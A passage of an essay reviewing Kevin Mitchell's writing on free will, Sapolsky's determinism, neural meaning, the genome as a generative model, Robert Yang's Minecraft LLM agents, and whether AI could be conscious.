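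These critics are close to compatibilism, the view that people can have free will even if physics allows only one future. Daniel Dennett, its best-known recent defender, argued that what matters is whether people act for their own reasons and would have acted differently in different circumstances. Mitchell replies that compatibilists take the existence of agents for granted. He asks why life would evolve at all in a deterministic universe, and why animals would spend so much energy choosing between actions if only one was ever possible.

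The reply is weak. Programmers have simulated evolution on ordinary computers using pseudo-random numbers, which a fixed formula produces, and the simulated organisms still adapt. A bacterium would find food just as well if its tumbles were unpredictable but fully determined. Comparing possible actions helps an animal because the comparison affects what it does, even if physics had already fixed the result.

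Choices could also be open even if physics is deterministic. The Brains Blog's *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will* treats free will as a higher-level phenomenon, as real as weather or markets. Many exact physical states fit the same description of the woman's beliefs and wishes. Some may lead her to accept and others to decline, so at the level of psychology both choices are open even if each physical state has only one future. Like Mitchell's account, this one uses multiple realisability, but it does not require indeterminism. Indeterminism may well be true, but the rest of Mitchell's account of agency, from the cell's need to maintain itself to human reflection, does not depend on it.

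### The disagreement with Sapolsky

Sapolsky's *Determined*, published in the same year as *Free Agents*, argues that people have no free will at all. A person's brain produces each action because of the state it was in just before, which depended on earlier states, and so on back through childhood and the womb to genes and human evolution. Nobody chose these causes, so Sapolsky thinks nobody deserves blame or praise for their actions. He accepts that quantum events are random but expects the randomness to cancel out long before it could affect behaviour.

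In *Undetermined* (2025), his reply in a journal symposium on the book, Mitchell accepts all of these influences, several of which he had written about in *Innate*, but denies that together they leave only one possible action. He compares a person to a judge. A constitution, laws and past cases do not provide an algorithm for the right sentence for every crime, because new cases combine the relevant facts in too many ways. The judge has to decide how much each fact should count. People likewise have to work out what matters in a new situation, with limited time and incomplete information, and often several options look equally good.

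This is a fair description of hard decisions, but it does not show that they could have gone differently. A computer program can also adjust the importance of each factor as it runs and still give the same answer every time it starts from the same state. The need for judgement means the brain does not store the answer in advance. To show that more than one answer was possible, Mitchell again has to rely on noise in the brain.

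His reply about character is stronger. People learn self-control as children and can later take charge of it themselves. Someone with a bad temper can practise walking away from arguments until it becomes easy. The person's calmer character then results partly from their own earlier choices, so unchosen causes alone did not produce it.

Sapolsky can ask why this person decided to work on their temper when others do not. Perhaps they had patient parents. Each earlier choice came from an earlier character, and tracing these back leads to a small child who had chosen nothing. Mitchell calls the argument circular, because Sapolsky denies that people have free will now on the grounds that they never had it before. The argument is closer to a regress than a circle, and it only works if control cannot develop gradually. Children do gain control gradually, and adults differ in how much they have,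 so it makes sense for responsibility to come in degrees too. This will not satisfy anyone who thinks people must be responsible for everything that made them who they are. Mitchell considers that standard incoherent, because every living thing carries the effects of its past.

Mitchell is not fully convinced by his own account of choice. He told Brain Inspired that, even after writing *Free Agents*, the question "still just niggles at me". Every decision depends on physical machinery, and he found it hard not to think that a decision is just that machinery working. He hopes that the meaning of the brain's patterns controls how the machinery works, which makes it important to explain how a pattern of activity can mean anything.

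### How signals come to stand for things

*The origins of meaning: From pragmatic control signals to semantic representations*, which Mitchell published in *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* in 2026, is about this problem. He wants to explain the change from control signals, which make something happen, to representations, which stand for something and can serve many purposes.

Potter and Mitchell had outlined the change in 2022. In a bacterium, the food signal only alters how often the cell tumbles. The cell cannot use it to remember food or plan for it. One could translate the signal as "there is food here" or "keep going", and nothing in the cell would favour either translation. The first nervous systems were probably like those of jellyfish, with sensors linked fairly directly to muscles.

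As animals became more complex, further layers of neurons evolved between the sensors and the muscles. A pattern of activity in these layers no longer has to produce one particular movement. For example, a pattern that occurs when a mouse in a field sees a hawk might make it freeze in the open but run if its burrow is close. Combined with a memory of the place, the same pattern might make the mouse avoid the field the next day, when no hawk is there. Because the pattern has several uses, it works more like information about a hawk than an order to run.

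The pattern does not need to resemble a hawk, any more than the word "hawk" does. Potter and Mitchell think many such patterns are arbitrary, and that the brain attaches one that happened to be active during the experience. The pattern is about hawks because of its grounding, its connection to hawks themselves. Hawks tend to set it off, and it guides actions that help the mouse survive them.

Mitchell says in one article that patterns of neural activity are about something. Stephen Downes responded on Downes.ca that neuroscientists can manage without "aboutness", as physicists and chemists do. A neuron responds to the pulses that reach it, whatever they stand for. Potter and Mitchell would answer that this explains what triggers the neuron but not why it responds to that pattern, which it does because such responses helped the animal or its ancestors survive. Their answer explains how the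 wiring came about, but an exact copy of the mouse's brain, with no ancestors and no past, would send the same signals to the same muscles.

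## How Mitchell came to write on artificial intelligence

*Free Agents* ends with a short epilogue on artificial agents. Big Think published a book excerpt on what general intelligence would require, and Mitchell extended the argument when asked about the epilogue on Brain Inspired in 2023.

### Why general intelligence might need an agent

The AI of that time was good at finding statistical patterns in huge amounts of data. Mitchell (2023) was impressed by what it could do, including how large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge amounts of text to predict and produce language, could hold a conversation. But he thought these systems failed on questions outside their training data. Animals cope with unfamiliar situations all the time, because they have to.

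His argument has four steps:

1. Intelligence shows in behaviour that suits a new situation.
2. Behaving well in a new situation takes knowledge of causes, because patterns from the past may no longer hold.
3. A system can get causal knowledge only by acting on the world and seeing what changes.
4. To act one way rather than another, a system needs a reason, and reasons exist only relative to a goal.

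The excerpt contains the first three, and Mitchell added the fourth on Brain Inspired. He concluded that creating artificial general intelligence (AGI) may require building an agent. It need not be a robot, since a program could act in a simulated world. Big Think's headline, *Why free will is required for true artificial intelligence*, goes further than the excerpt, in which Mitchell calls only for agency. Free will, as he defines it, also requires the ability to reason about one's own reasons.

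The third step is the most doubtful. Suppose a system only watches a barometer, and the needle falls before every storm. Its records can't show whether the falling needle causes the storm or a drop in air pressure causes both. Holding the needle still would rule out the first explanation, because the storm would come anyway. Mitchell is right that watching often cannot settle such questions and that somebody has to experiment, but that need not be the learner. Most people who know that penicillin kills bacteria have never tested it. The text that LLMs learn from is full of reports of what happened when somebody tried something, from clinical trials to complaints about cars that started once the owner changed the battery.

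Since 2023, developers have also let LLMs run programs, search the web, read the results and try again. These systems, called agents, now finish long tasks. In mathematics, they write proofs that a program called a proof checker can test step by step. AI systems have also proved conjectures that nobody had proved. The cognitive scientist Steve Fleming (2026) wrote of "staggering advances in mathematics in the past few weeks" in *Unconscious by default?*.

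Mitchell's observation that AI breaks down on unfamiliar problems has therefore become much less accurate, but his claim about action has held up better. When a proof checker rejects a step, the agent changes it and resubmits, which is much closer to experimenting than to passively receiving data. Still, an agent can't learn much about causes in the physical world from a proof checker, and agents of this kind have learned a great deal before they take any action. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes how developers first optimise a model to predict text and then equip it with tools for control, whereas brains are for controlling a body and predict as a by-product. Developers also train models by rewarding them for completing tasks, so action does contribute to what they learn, but much of their competence comes from prediction.

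An AI agent that writes proofs has a goal, but the goal comes from the people who set the task, and the agent is no better or worse off if the proof fails. Whether Mitchell's conclusion holds therefore depends on what he requires of an agent. If pursuing an assigned goal with tools is enough, he was right that general intelligence needs agents, and companies are building them. If an agent must also have something at stake, then systems that are not agents already do much of what he expected only agents to do.

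Mitchell also argues that natural intelligence works with little experience, energy and time, and he suspects that these shortages force animals to extract general principles. The success of AI agents in mathematics has no bearing on either claim, because those agents have learned from more text than a person could read in a lifetime.

The host of Brain Inspired asked whether an artificial agent would have to maintain itself, as a cell does. Mitchell had an intuition that life is special in some way but found it "hard to articulate". Organisms have one master goal, staying alive, which gives their other goals a point. He thought engineers could probably build an artificial system with the same architecture, and that some other master goal might also work. He called it a "very much open question" whether an artificial intelligence would have to be artificial life.

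### The genome as a generative model

At the end of that interview, Mitchell mentioned "the germ of an idea" that joined genetics to neuroscience. He suspected that a genome contains a kind of model of the organism, and that it enables the organism to grow a brain that models the world. He developed the idea about the genome with Nick Cheney, a computer scientist at the University of Vermont. *The Genomic Code* (Mitchell and Cheney, 2024) uses machine learning to explain biology and does not claim that AI is alive. Trinity College Dublin's *Unlocking nature's code* (2025) announced the paper's publication in *Trends in Genetics*.

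They try to explain how a single fertilised cell can become a cat. *Innate* had described a developmental program rather than a plan of the finished brain, but the word "program" suggests explicit instructions carried out in order. A recipe is a closer comparison, because a baker relies on chemistry that the recipe never mentions, but it explains little about how genes guide development.

Mitchell and Cheney prefer to compare the genome with part of an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input. An encoder passes a picture of a horse through smaller and smaller layers to a narrow bottleneck. A decoder then expands it back into a picture, and training adjusts the network's connections to bring the copy closer to the original. The bottleneck is too small to hold every picture in full, so the network has to capture what horses have in common. The values at the bottleneck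 are called latent variables, and none of them has to correspond to a leg or a tail. A variational autoencoder stores each value as a probability distribution and draws from it at random, so it can produce horses that were not in the training pictures.

In the analogy, evolution is the encoder, the genome is the bottleneck and the growing embryo is the decoder. Genes that regulate one another form a network, and the strength of each connection depends on how readily a protein binds to a stretch of DNA. Natural selection changes these strengths over generations, whereas a machine-learning algorithm would adjust them to reduce an error.

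This helps explain how breeders can change one trait while leaving the average of others alone, even though most traits depend on thousands of genetic variants and most variants affect several traits. Some image generators can make a face older without adding glasses. Both features depend on many latent variables, but the combination that controls age can be independent of the one that controls glasses. Mitchell and Cheney think combinations of genetic variants work the same way.

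They acknowledge where the comparison fails. An embryo builds new decoders as it grows, because each new type of cell reads the genome differently. A new machine-learning model usually starts from random connections, but a kitten inherits a model that evolution has already compressed. An autoencoder's variety comes from random draws at the bottleneck, while an embryo's comes from noisy chemistry during decoding, which is the source of the developmental variation described in *Innate*.

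The encoder is the weakest part of the analogy. An autoencoder's encoder computes a code from a picture, but nothing in nature computes a genome from a cat. Instead, genomes vary, and those that happen to produce successful cats become more common. Mitchell and Cheney acknowledge how indirect this is and say only that genomes and autoencoders share some abstract principles. So far the analogy mostly organises facts that geneticists already knew. It may be more immediately useful to researchers who evolve artificial creatures on computers. They usually hand-write the rules that turn an artificial genome into a body, and could use machine learning to find them instead.

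### Robert Yang's Minecraft agents

In *‘Digital humans’ in a virtual world*, Mitchell (2025) interviewed Robert Yang, a former MIT neuroscientist who runs the company Altera. Early in the interview, Mitchell gave his view that making LLMs larger will not lead to AGI. He said that LLMs are not alive or anchored in the world, that "they can't die", and that they have no goals and are "not doing anything".

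Mitchell had left open in 2023 whether an intelligent agent must be alive, and he offered no new argument that it must. He then spent the interview admiring agents that are not alive and that use LLMs throughout. His objection makes most sense as an objection to scaling alone, without giving the system a real or simulated body or anything to do.

Yang's agents live in Minecraft, a video game in which players dig and build. Each agent has several modules, most of which are LLMs with different written instructions. One infers what other characters want, another plans, and others choose words or movements. The modules send each other messages in ordinary language, so Yang's team doesn't have to train each one separately or invent a code for the messages.

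The agents can also get bored. A number rises steadily over time and falls whenever another LLM judges that something interesting has happened. If the number passes a threshold the team set, the agent's main controller receives the message "You feel bored" and can look for something else to do. A harder problem was that agents would promise a player an object and then not hand it over, because one module chose the words and another chose the action. The team solved this by making the agent form an intention first and send it to both modules.

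Mitchell told Yang it "blew my mind" that an agent could pick up a pickaxe, dig with it and tell another agent what it was doing. He wanted to know how the word was grounded, or connected to the object. A software library called Mineflayer translates the game's internal code for the object into the English word, and the LLM has already learned from human writing what people do with pickaxes. If the game contains an object with a made-up name, the programmers can add an explanation wherever the name appears. Outside a game, a model that handles images could name objects in camera images.

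Much of this grounding therefore comes from the people who wrote the library and the training text. That alone doesn't make it fake, since children also learn most words from other people. The pickaxe triggers the word, which guides useful digging, much as the sight of a hawk triggers a pattern in a mouse's brain that guides its escape. But the mouse has more to lose, since Yang's agents don't fear dying in the game and the team can bring them back.

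In simulations with up to 1,000 agents, some behaviour surprised even the team. One day its chief technology officer found torches all over the ground. Some agents had failed to find a group of villagers and reported them lost, and the mayor had called for a search party. The mayor's son, a recent convert to a religion of pasta, combined the search with a religious event and persuaded others to plant torches to guide the villagers home. The team had told the priest to spread the religion and the mayor to run the town, but it had not told any agent to plant torches.

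Mitchell asked whether the agents' behaviour was deterministic, which matters to his theory of free will. Yang explained that an LLM has a setting called temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is. At temperature zero, two runs of a simulation from the same starting point are almost identical. Yang could therefore ask an agent in the second run what it would do next and know from the first run that its answer was wrong. Mitchell remarked that one can turn determinism up or down. But turning it down only makes an agent less predictable. Forming an intention before they spoke or moved gave the agents better control, and that works at any temperature.

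Unlike Mitchell, the biologist Johannes Jaeger denies that machines running algorithms can be agents at all. He argues that an organism builds itself and has to work out what matters in a world that nobody has defined for it, while an algorithm works only with what its programmers have defined. His description of algorithms fits Minecraft, which has a fixed list of objects, better than it fits an agent that has to navigate unfamiliar software.

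Some philosophers argue, by contrast, that an AI system could have free will. They judge this by whether the best explanation of its behaviour refers to its goals, its options and its control over which option it takes. All of these can be real at the level of psychology even if the code determines every step. The torches, for example, are hard to explain without mentioning the search party.

Mitchell agrees with these philosophers that an artificial agent is possible. Like Jaeger, he thinks its goals have to be anchored in something. He has suggested that a master goal other than staying alive might serve as the anchor, but without an example it is hard to tell which machines would qualify.

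### Whether AI could become conscious

Mitchell also asked Yang whether it feels like anything to be one of the agents. This question concerns consciousness, which is different from agency (acting for one's own reasons) and from understanding (grasping what words are about, or what causes what). In Mitchell's theory, a bacterium is an agent but need not have experiences. Yang used "conscious" for information that reaches an agent's main controller and that the agent can report, and did not claim that the agents feel anything.

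Mitchell (2026) took up the question of whether AI could become conscious in *Could AI become conscious?*, a blog post of 2 November. He was responding to *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be*, a *Nature* article by the neuroscientist Anil Seth, the philosopher Ned Block and the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi (2026). Mitchell agrees with them that there is no good reason to think current systems are conscious. He also shares their suspicion of the motives behind talk of AI rights and welfare, given the "much more real and pressing ethical issues" that a "largely unregulated industry" raises. He says nothing more about regulation in his discussion of the article.

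He disagrees with them about future systems. He reads them as arguing that conscious AI is impossible in principle, which he says "feels like a stretch". But in the sentence he quotes, they say only that consciousness is "extraordinarily unlikely", at least in the digital, silicon-based systems behind today's technology. Seth allows in his longer article, *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, that conscious AI becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. The dispute is therefore narrower than Mitchell makes it sound, and concerns how strong the evidence is for "extraordinarily unlikely".

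Seth and colleagues argue first that intelligence and consciousness are different. People see a mind behind fluent language more readily than behind AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Mitchell accepts the distinction. He asks whether a calculator multiplies at all, or whether multiplication just happens inside it, and suggests that a chatbot's "reasoning" may also just happen in its circuits. But he points out that the distinction doesn't settle whether future systems will be conscious, since a machine can be intelligent with or without consciousness.

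Fleming's stronger objection is that Seth and colleagues define intelligence so broadly that it covers the performance of any function. Anything scientists measure in a machine then counts as intelligence, even if it closely resembles what accompanies consciousness in people. Researchers study human consciousness by comparing conscious with unconscious processing, and they have linked consciousness to functions such as monitoring one's own thoughts. If those functions can never count as evidence of consciousness in a machine, the definition settles whether machines are conscious before anyone runs an experiment. Mitchell makes a related complaint about Seth, who has long urged researchers to study such functions instead of asking why there is experience at all.

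The second argument is against computational functionalism, the view that the right computation is enough for consciousness, whatever hardware it runs on. Mitchell also rejects this view if "computation" means chains of the simple binary operations that transistors perform. But he sees an alternative besides the view that consciousness needs living tissue. He calls it non-computational functionalism, on which what matters is the operation, and different materials might carry it out. Neuroscientists can describe what a circuit achieves, such as keeping track of which way an animal is heading, without treating the brain as a digital computer. They simulate the circuit on a computer, but that doesn't make the brain a computer, just as simulating a storm doesn't make the storm one.

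This is a real third option, but it doesn't settle whether a digital chip could be conscious. A chip in a robot can track the robot's heading rather than just simulate tracking it, so by that standard digital hardware can perform at least some of the operations. If consciousness depends on operations that a chip can only simulate, Mitchell would need to say which ones.

The third argument is that consciousness may depend on biology itself. According to The Splintered Mind's *The Appeal of (Semi-?) Biological Naturalism about Consciousness* (2026), any such argument must name a biological property, show that ordinary AI systems can't have it, and show that consciousness needs it. Seth's candidate is autopoiesis, the process by which a living system continually regenerates its own components. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has suggested metabolism. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *Does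 consciousness require biology?*, Block points to the biological processes that carry out the brain's computations. Mitchell finds little evidence in any of the three authors' writing that such properties matter for consciousness, though he allows that *Nature* gave them little space. Fleming wonders why only consciousness should depend on overlooked biology, when planning and imagination might too.

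Mitchell's demand for evidence is consistent with his own theory, which starts with a cell that keeps rebuilding itself. He uses self-maintenance only to explain how a system can have a goal. It does not follow that the system feels anything, and Seth would need a further argument to show that it does. So Mitchell can doubt that consciousness needs biology and still think that an agent needs something at stake.

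Seth and colleagues fear that people who think AI is conscious will give it concern that humans and other animals need more. Fleming replies that people might accept that machines have all the functions they associate with consciousness and still not owe them moral concern. He suggests another role for biology, since living things may earn that concern through their frailty and their constant need to keep themselves going.
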